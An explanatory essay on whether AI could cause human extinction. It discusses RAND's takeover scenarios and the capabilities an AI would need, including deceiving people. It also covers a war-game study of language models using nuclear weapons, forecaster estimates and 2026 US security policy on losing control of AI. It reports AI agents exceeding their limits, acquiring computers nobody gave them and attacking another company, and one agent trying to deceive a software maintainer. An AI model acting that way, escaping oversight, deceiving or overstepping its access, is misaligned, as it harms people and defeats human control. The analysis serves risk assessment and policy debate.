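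The team's third route, heating the planet, produced the most surprising result. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic people produce each year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and says it may refute the team's hypothesis.

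The difficulty is doing it unnoticed. To make 300 megatons over 20 years, an AI system would have to run and disguise factories producing about 41,000 tonnes a day. It would also have to hide the effects, even though scientists anywhere can measure gases in the air. According to the report, it is unclear what AI would add to such a plan.

An attacker could combine these methods. A pathogen would not need to stay more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres, and the few people left would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Extinction might therefore be easier to cause than it looks when each method is judged separately. But a combined attack would require control of more systems, and each one would give people another chance to notice.

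RAND's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice the plan
- the ability to keep working without people to maintain it

Vermeer says an AI system that lacked any of these would fail, but accepts that somebody might build one with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases, watch for pandemics and fund AI safety research.

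People who fear superintelligence would dispute the first item on the list, an intention to kill. They think people could die as a side effect of an AI system's other projects, much as animals die when a city expands over their habitat. RAND's team is probably right that nobody could carry out its three scenarios by accident. But a machine economy that kept growing with no regard for people might take the farmland or overheat the planet without aiming to kill anyone. It would first need control of much of the world's industry, and machines to run it, so the practical obstacles would remain even if no intention to kill were needed.

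### Machines that still need people

The last item on RAND's list is the hardest to meet with present technology. AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and repair. RAND's report says that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI system would then stop before it could reach the survivors.

Some parts of that infrastructure would last longer than others. If one chip in ten failed each year and nobody replaced any, half would still work after six and a half years, so a shortage of chips would not stop the system quickly. Electricity is a more urgent problem. Software can balance supply and demand on a grid, but someone has to deliver fuel, clear fallen trees and replace burnt-out transformers. An AI system with its own solar panels and batteries might keep a few copies running for years, but it could not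 make new chips, which require specialised factories and materials from many countries.

To keep running without people, an AI system would therefore need robots that could do the work of miners, electricians, lorry drivers and chip engineers, and could build more robots. Armed drones would not be enough, because they only have to fly to a target and explode, while a robot that replaces an electrician has to deal with thousands of different faults in buildings designed for people. The earlier calculation of drone production led to the same obstacle, since a swarm that killed its suppliers would soon run out of drones. Progress in repair robots is therefore a better guide to the risk of extinction than the size of drone fleets.

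Companies are trying to build such robots for ordinary commercial reasons. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND raises the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving as bodies for a hostile AI system. It is most concerned about robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and can run AI on board. RAND expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks existing security practices could reduce those risks if companies applied them properly.

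RAND has also rehearsed a related emergency in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which Vermeer co-wrote, describes four runs of the exercise.

An AI system's dependence on human physical labor gives people time. A system that needs electricians has a strong reason to keep them alive, but only until it can replace them. That reason also exists only if the system has goals that extend beyond the attack. One built by a doomsday cult might not, though it would still have to keep running long enough to kill the survivors.

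### Subjection without extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, argues that RAND's team studied the wrong problem. Its reply, *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, points out that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The same share of today's world population would be about a million people. An AI system that had taken control this way could then kill everyone over any length of time, if that were its goal.

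The example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but it leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had soldiers to occupy it. An AI system would need robots or human collaborators to do the same. The occupation also ended after five years, when other countries defeated Germany. A worldwide takeover would leave no outside power to reverse it, but the AI system would have to defeat every such power first.

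The Observatory argues that an AI system without enough robots could use people instead. It could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire workers, or manipulate news and social media so that people didn't resist. Many of the workers might never learn who they were working for. RAND's team agrees that deception would be necessary, but counts it among the obstacles. The British test provides some evidence for both sides, since the agent tried to deceive a software maintainer but failed. If a plan relied on thousands of people, many of them would have a chance to become suspicious.

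An AI system that needed people to maintain its power stations would have more reason to subjugate them than to kill them. Its control would be less secure, though, because workers could strike or sabotage the machines for as long as it needed them. Human dictators have the same problem, and some have still ruled for decades by paying one group to control the rest. An AI ruler would not grow old, but it probably could not be sure of permanent control until robots could do the essential work. The state of robotics therefore matters to both outcomes, though subjugation requires less advanced robots than extinction does.

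RAND's result is more reassuring under Congress's definition of existential risk than under Bostrom's, because the team did not assess whether humanity could be permanently subjugated.

The Observatory also objects that RAND's team had no reason to limit a future AI system to three methods, since a system far more intelligent than the team might find others. A reader replied that the Observatory had not named one. A list of threats made today may well be incomplete, just as one made in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons. But if people can always appeal to methods nobody can imagine, no analysis could ever count against the threat. The Observatory concedes that calculations would do little to prove or disprove its own scenario.

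### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21. Nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, an often-quoted result that seems to suggest AI systems would readily start a nuclear war.

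On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. If a model chose a nuclear action, there was a 5–15% chance that an accident would make it more severe, and only the side that had the accident would know it was an accident.

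| Most severe stage reached | Share of the 21 games |
|---|---|
| At least the use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons | 95% |
| At least a threat to attack the enemy's homeland with nuclear weapons | 76% |
| All-out nuclear war | 14% (3 games) |

The 95% figure refers mainly to battlefield nuclear weapons. The only game without nuclear use was a 40-turn match in which GPT-5.2 played against itself. In two of the three all-out wars, an accident escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2, while Gemini chose the third deliberately. Claude never chose all-out war, though it used battlefield weapons in 86% of its games.

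GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without a deadline would have made it look safer. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. No model made a concession, even a symbolic one, although eight of the available actions were concessions or forms of surrender.

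The rules encouraged some of this. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. One of the two leader roles specified a high tolerance for risk, and in some scenarios the models were told that their opportunity might not come again. No people played the game for comparison, but in an earlier study by other researchers, which Payne cites, language models were considerably more aggressive than human security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's rules therefore probably do not fully explain the models' behaviour.

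Presenting a decision as a game may also change what a model decides. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on a choice about launching nuclear weapons. When the researchers asked directly, several models refused to answer. When they presented the same choice as a move in a board game, all nine played. A model's behavior in a war game therefore may not show what it would advise a president. This offers limited reassurance, because when Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real targets, it often treated them as simulated.

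Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, but expects AI to play a growing part in choosing targets and judging how a crisis might escalate. The study gives governments a reason to test such systems under time pressure before relying on them, but it is poor evidence about extinction. The percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games, and newer models may behave differently. None of the models was pursuing a goal of its own or trying to escape control. RAND's analysis implies that some people would survive even the worst outcome in the game.

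### What forecasters and researchers have estimated

Researchers can't test the risk of extinction by experiment, so some have asked people to estimate it. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the likelihood of various dangers and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI specialist put it at 3%, a gap that months of debate had done little to narrow.

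Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's predictions with the outcomes of some of its short-term questions. AI progressed much faster than most participants expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

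The results do not show that the specialists were also nearer the truth about extinction. Over all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants with the most accurate short-term forecasts were no more or less worried about extinction than the rest. People whose low estimates of extinction risk depended on slow AI progress have reason to raise them, but those who think humanity would survive an AI attack have less reason to.

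The 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked many more people but gave them less time to think. Its median answer was 5%, but Kauk (2026) calculates in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The survey asked some researchers about extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by any future AI advances, and their median was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower possibility cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question affected at least some of these answers.

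In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of why people disagree about the risk from AI. In it, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap.

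The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The median sceptic gave AI a 30% chance of causing extinction or some other extremely bad outcome within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly AI could become dangerous and how well people would adapt. Both groups said it would matter a great deal whether evaluators found, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. OpenAI's agents did acquire computers that nobody had given them, but people could still shut the agents down.

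Some more recent personal estimates are far higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade at over 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't agree to slow down.

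Franzen, a technology journalist, is more worried about people using AI to hurt one another than about losing control of it. He argues that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. But a very capable system could care about almost anything, so intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would value humanity, just as it doesn't guarantee a wish to dominate. His stronger argument is that people could defend themselves with AI systems of comparable power, provided those systems did not share the attacker's flaws.

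The table lists the main estimates. All the group figures are medians except the one from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that figure in an updated version.

| Who answered | Outcome and deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
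| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Sceptics, 2024 exercise | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried participants, 2024 exercise | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within a decade | Over 10% |

### Why the numbers don't settle the matter

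These estimates cover different periods, which can hide how far apart they are. Hubinger's 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it covers ten years and theirs covered 78. If the risk were spread evenly over each period, Hubinger's annual risk would be more than 200 times theirs, and it would add up to over 50% if it continued until 2100. Hubinger may not believe that, since someone could expect the danger to be greatest when companies first build superintelligence and to decline afterward.

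Nobody can check how accurate these estimates are. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive to check the forecast. Forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions, but in the tournament those records did not help identify whose extinction estimates to trust. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given an estimate of 10–20%, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

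The answer also depends heavily on whom researchers ask. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% to a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. In a September 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, which Franzen cites, 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. The firm is aligned with the Democrats, and critics have accused it of asking leading questions about AI.

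Agreement among estimates is weak evidence if they all come from the same sources. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating an average of what people had written. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. That might reflect better understanding or different training. Human experts also read each other's estimates, so their answers are not fully independent either.

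Vermeer's team doubted that such percentages help governments make policy, and preferred to ask what an AI system would need in order to succeed. This is more practical because observers can check whether robots can run a power station, but not whether the right number is 1% or 10%. People would still have to judge how likely an AI system is to acquire all four capabilities, and they would probably disagree for many of the same reasons.

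An estimate also depends on a guess about what people will do. Williams makes this explicit by giving his 70% only for the case where nobody regulates AI or slows it down, but others leave the guess unstated. The superforecasters' number for Carlsmith's argument was low because they assumed containment would succeed. If a government took that number as a reason not to prepare, it would make successful containment less likely.

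## How the United States has treated AI as a security matter

The American government can do more than any other to prepare for a loss of control of AI, because most of the leading AI companies are American. In 2023 it began requiring developers to report on models that might evade human control. By 2025 it treated AI mainly as a race with China. The events of 2026 led officials to discuss loss of control again, but federal testing of new models is still voluntary.

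### Biden's reporting rules

President Joe Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023, covers fraud, discrimination and jobs as well as security. Much of it is based on the view that AI is a tool. Biden wrote that AI takes its principles from its makers, its users and its training data.

The order applies its strictest rules to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks dangerous to national security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its three examples of such tasks are helping amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. Unlike the first two dangers, which come from the user, the third can come from the model itself.

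Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of such models report to the government. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself. Until officials could agree on a better threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It also covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 calculations a second, which at full theoretical speed would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 calculations.

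Companies had to report, but did not need permission to train or release anything. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of danger, as DeepSeek's R1 later showed.

A year later Biden (2024), in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, gave more weight to the race. He warned that moving too slowly risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", and he made bringing skilled foreign AI workers into the country a national security priority. He also told the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to test at least two frontier models before their release if the companies agreed. The tests had to cover weapons, hacking and "system autonomy", including whether a model could behave maliciously by itself or automate the development of other models that could. Automating that development comes close to recursive self-improvement.

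Biden treated the two aims as compatible, since a country that leads in AI has more say over how others build it. But the tests were voluntary, so a company that wanted to move faster could refuse them.

### From safety to dominance

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In a second order that month, the White House (2025) told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to write an action plan.

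The plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared in July 2025. Its opening, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), says the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race. The plan therefore rests on the national-power argument. The comparison also suggests that fear of losing control of AI did not motivate the plan, since the Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon without endangering anyone. The law firm Steptoe thinks the plan's security measures are broad enough to affect almost the whole AI industry.

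The plan did recommend research into how AI models work and how to control them, mainly because armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

The testing programme also continued, under the new name Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, describes voluntary agreements under which the center examines models before release, mainly for risks involving hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Biden's list had also included system autonomy.

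The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) includes AI in one of its five "core, vital national interests". The other four concern the Western Hemisphere, trade and the Indo-Pacific, Europe, and the Middle East. Trump's staff criticised earlier strategies as "laundry lists", so inclusion in this shorter list means more than it would have in those. The interest that covers AI is that American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, should "drive the world forward". It concerns who leads in AI, and a system escaping its American developers would not count as a failure to lead.

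### Early access to frontier models

In the spring of 2026, officials and security experts grew worried about how well new models, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was not yet public, could find software flaws. CIO Dive reports that Trump dropped a draft order on the subject after the industry objected, then signed another about two weeks later. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order he signed, is dated 2 June.

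It asks the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, to use a secret test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government helps choose those partners so that organizations such as power station operators and banks can look for flaws in their own systems before criminals do.

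| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Dangerous general-purpose models, including any that could evade human control | Models above a secret threshold of hacking ability |
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access for the government |
| When it applies | From the planning of training onwards | Shortly before release |
| Permission needed | No | No, and the order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement |

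The June order is much closer to the normal technology view than its language about "global AI dominance" suggests. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, it focuses mainly on protecting the systems an attacker would target. It calls for a clearing house to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws, and for better defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or an escaped AI agent.

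However, the order leaves two large gaps in protection against loss of control. A model good at deceiving its supervisors but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The review also comes just before release, so it would not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Biden's rule applied during training, but the report it required to the Commerce Department would not have stopped the attack either.

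The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI agents to break into computers. The main federal hacking law generally requires that somebody acted knowingly or intentionally. That requirement fits the Russia-based developers and other hackers in Anthropic's misuse report better than OpenAI, which had told its agents to attack something else.

### Who controls a military AI system

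The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude on classified networks, and in early 2026 it demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Congress created that label for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage or spy on American systems. The label can cost a company far more than its own military contracts, because other defence contractors may have to stop using its products in their Pentagon work.

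Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither settled whether the label was legal.

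The Pentagon argued that Anthropic, an unelected company, should not constrain how an elected president commands the armed forces. It said that companies that make fighter jets do not choose their targets, and that an army could lose a war if it had to ask a supplier's permission during the fighting. Anthropic replied that its models were not reliable enough to choose whom to kill. It also argued that surveillance laws were out of date, because AI can assemble scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

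Before the break, the Pentagon had also threatened to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to obtain safety reports. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

Both sides regarded Claude as a tool and disagreed about who should set its limits. Anthropic's point about reliability comes closest to the worry about loss of control, but an unreliable weapon can kill the wrong people without having goals of its own.

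NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* notes that the dispute was still going on when Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11 on 5 June. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. The White House told agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knew and approved. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum does not name Anthropic.

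*President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a White House fact sheet published with NSPM-11, blames Biden's memorandum for making the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to buy the most advanced models from several companies, within months and without "unnecessary barriers".

NSPM-11 also requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor and correct the system. A system that met both definitions would be a tool in the sense relevant to this dispute. Trump's staff were therefore claiming that military AI should stay a tool, whatever they expected of AI in general.

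The rule about suppliers could work against that aim. If a company found its model misbehaving on a military network, it would need approval before switching the model off or making a major repair, even though its engineers would probably understand the fault sooner than anyone at the Pentagon. Officials could approve quickly, though, and if the company kept a remote off switch, a foreign spy might steal it.

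Commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from the June documents. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC, a civil liberties group, complains that NSPM-11 tells agencies very little about how to protect constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two directives together as more cautious than Trump's 2025 actions. Both readings have some support, because the government became more careful about hackers and more eager to give AI to soldiers.

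### Leading as a form of protection

The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, contains one of the administration's clearest statements about very advanced AI. It says that "approaching or achieving artificial general intelligence could present fundamentally new opportunities and threats". According to the strategy, the country must protect itself against threats from early-stage technologies, but this "cannot mean halting technological progress". It argues that the United States should instead lead in these technologies, so that a breakthrough elsewhere does not surprise it.

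This reasoning works well against a foreign threat, because a country with the best AI researchers is more likely to recognise a Chinese breakthrough and know how to respond. It works badly if the technology itself is the threat, since the leading country will probably be the first to encounter a new failure. This had happened a month earlier in the Hugging Face attack, when one American company's agents attacked another American company.

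The strategy does allow for "cooperative mutual restraint" where an agreement would deny rivals an advantage and save American money, and gives the bans on biological and chemical weapons as examples. It also calls for continually assessing where restraint would serve American interests. Officials who came to fear losing control of AI could therefore propose an agreement to slow down without contradicting the strategy, as long as they could argue that the agreement would help the United States compete.

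The same document describes resilience in terms that people worried about AI could accept. Its model is the nuclear triad, in which submarines, land-based missiles and bombers have different weaknesses, so no single breakthrough defeats all three. It calls for other critical systems to fail gradually rather than all at once. Amodei fears the opposite situation with AI, in which many models could share one flaw.

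### "Hoax", "Frankenstein" and a task force

Amodei's September call to slow down forced the administration to respond to the fear of losing control of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Around the same time, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade".

On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). In the same post he boasted that his administration had stopped Amodei from doing bad things, an account in which the danger comes from people and a strong leader can deal with them.

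Vice President JD Vance told reporters that AI companies' requests for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse", though he also wanted the technology regulated intelligently. In 2023, Yann LeCun had similarly accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Vance was less certain about the motive, and said on the *All-In Podcast* that people he knew considered Amodei sincere.

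His main complaint there was that companies were asking for world government to protect people from something those same companies were building. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to NDTV. If it was too late to stop, he said, they should build defences. He added that Anthropic was refusing to give its new hacking tool to businesses that desperately needed it to protect themselves.

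Vance is right that defenders need early access, and the June order had tried to arrange it. But a tool that helps a bank find flaws would also help a thief find them, so a company has to be careful about who gets it. A bigger problem with his advice to stop is that if Anthropic stopped alone, its competitors would carry on. This is why Amodei wanted governments to make everyone slow down together. The administration uses the same reasoning when it refuses to slow down alone because China would not.

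Vance has seen AI as a tool for some time. In 2025 he compared it to the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, a hero of the American Revolution, and called both "weapons that are dangerous in the wrong hands". The comparison assumes that AI, like a sword, doesn't act by itself, whereas Amodei worried that it might.

Policy then changed faster than rhetoric. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed to be managed carefully, but said his government opposed "any form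 of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

Trump's position had changed, since he would not need a task force to deal with a danger he thought was a hoax. But his condition about China put the race first. Guardrails that noticeably slowed American companies would not meet that condition, even if they were the ones most likely to prevent a loss of control.

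In early December the government went further in one field, cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transfers secret. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards.

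This is the closest the government has come to pacing, and it shows that officials will ask American companies to slow down when they consider a capability dangerous enough. But the reported request was aimed at nonproliferation. The NSA wanted to keep code-breaking methods away from people who might use them, and the report gives no indication that the agency feared the models would use the methods by themselves.

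### What the intelligence agencies wrote

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the American agencies' official list of threats every year. Its *2026 Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) came out on 18 March, four months before the Hugging Face attack. It calls AI a "defining technology" of the century, and AI's use in combat and economic competition is a major theme, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment has three parts, on the homeland, technological challenges and other threats. AI appears in the second part, beside quantum computing, according to Wang's *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026). Drug cartels, migration and terrorism lead the part on the homeland.

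In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, the journalist Klippenstein (2026) looked for warnings about AI itself in the assessment and quoted three passages. In one, the agencies call it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". In another, they want engineers to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before anyone deploys certain applications widely. In the third, they say only that they expect AI and quantum computing to have a significant effect on national security.

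Klippenstein concludes that the agencies believe AI magnifies existing threats, and he thinks they are right. The Department of Homeland Security's assessment for 2025, which he also quotes, supports this reading by describing AI as "adding layers of complexity" to existing threats such as propaganda, fraud and terrorism.

Two of his three quotations, though, are about keeping control of machines, which is a worry about AI itself, even if a mild one. The agencies did not describe how people might lose control or how likely it was. They did not mention extinction, but this is only weak evidence that they had studied the possibility and rejected it. Intelligence agencies focus mostly on foreign governments and armed groups, not on American companies' research models. The assessment also covers the most serious threats of the coming year, while most forecasts of extinction concern a much more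 distant future.

These warnings were brief, but in October, seven months later, Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of superintelligence. Under NSPM-11, issued in June, the intelligence agencies' formal instructions were to prioritize collecting information about foreign AI that threatens American security or competitiveness. The next annual assessment will be a good test of whether the appointment changed what the agencies study.

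### Chips

Export controls on AI chips are the government's strongest compulsory measure, and they fall mainly on China. Earlier rules restricted the sale of advanced chips, but Chinese developers got round those rules by renting time on chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

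The controls may slow Chinese companies considerably. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Chip controls fit the national-power argument best, because they slow a rival without slowing American companies. People who fear superintelligence often support them too, because chips are relatively easy to monitor. But a government that is racing would use the time gained to pull further ahead, while one that fears losing control would use it to slow down at home.

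The United States has sometimes put trade ahead of even its AI race with China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they help the United States compete by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology. As of early December 2026, Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun.

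### Congress after the midterms

Congress has left most of this to the president. According to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), Trump signed an order in December 2025 intended to counter state AI laws, and in March 2026 he sent Congress recommendations for a single federal approach. An executive order is a weak basis for safety policy because the next president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's AI order.

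Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) reports that AI probably decided few votes outside some local contests, but that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups favouring safety rules did well. It describes strong legislation as much more likely than before.

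A new law would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. If proposals such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have not passed when the old Congress ends in January, they will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Congressional subpoenas may have an effect sooner than bills, because a committee can demand documents and testimony without the president's agreement. A committee could ask OpenAI why nobody stopped its agents for days. Unlike METR's inquiry, a committee's would not depend on OpenAI's terms.

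### Race or loss of control

The five signs of a real security priority give different results for the race and for loss of control.

| Sign | Winning the race | Preventing loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy documents | AI leadership is part of one of five vital interests | The August strategy mentions possible threats from artificial general intelligence |
| Official in charge | Cabinet secretaries have deadlines from the president | The director of national intelligence has led a task force since October |
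| Money | The Pentagon is planning a new command and more computing facilities | NSPM-11 gives priority to research on controllable AI, if Congress provides the money |
| Legal powers | Chip sales need licences | Companies may volunteer for tests |
| Intelligence | Agencies must give priority to foreign AI | The threat assessment contains brief warnings about autonomy |

The race clearly shows the first sign and has most of the others. It is less clearly a top priority in the budget, because Congress has not yet approved the Autonomous Warfare Command's special funding, and part of NSPM-11 depends on future appropriations.

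The second sign is the strongest evidence that the United States treats loss of control as a security matter. Clayton advises the president directly and oversees the intelligence agencies, so his appointment gives the subject a senior sponsor. But a director of national intelligence cannot ordinarily give orders to the Commerce Department, which tests models, or to the Pentagon, which buys them. Whether the Super Intelligence Force matters will depend on how much authority Trump gives it and whether it focuses on American or Chinese systems.

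Defence against AI-assisted hacking falls between the two. The government has given agencies firm deadlines to protect their networks and asked American companies to hold back dangerous research. It treats hacking as urgent partly because hackers have already used AI against real targets, so officials can act without settling any argument about superintelligence. Better-defended networks would also give an escaped AI agent fewer places to go.

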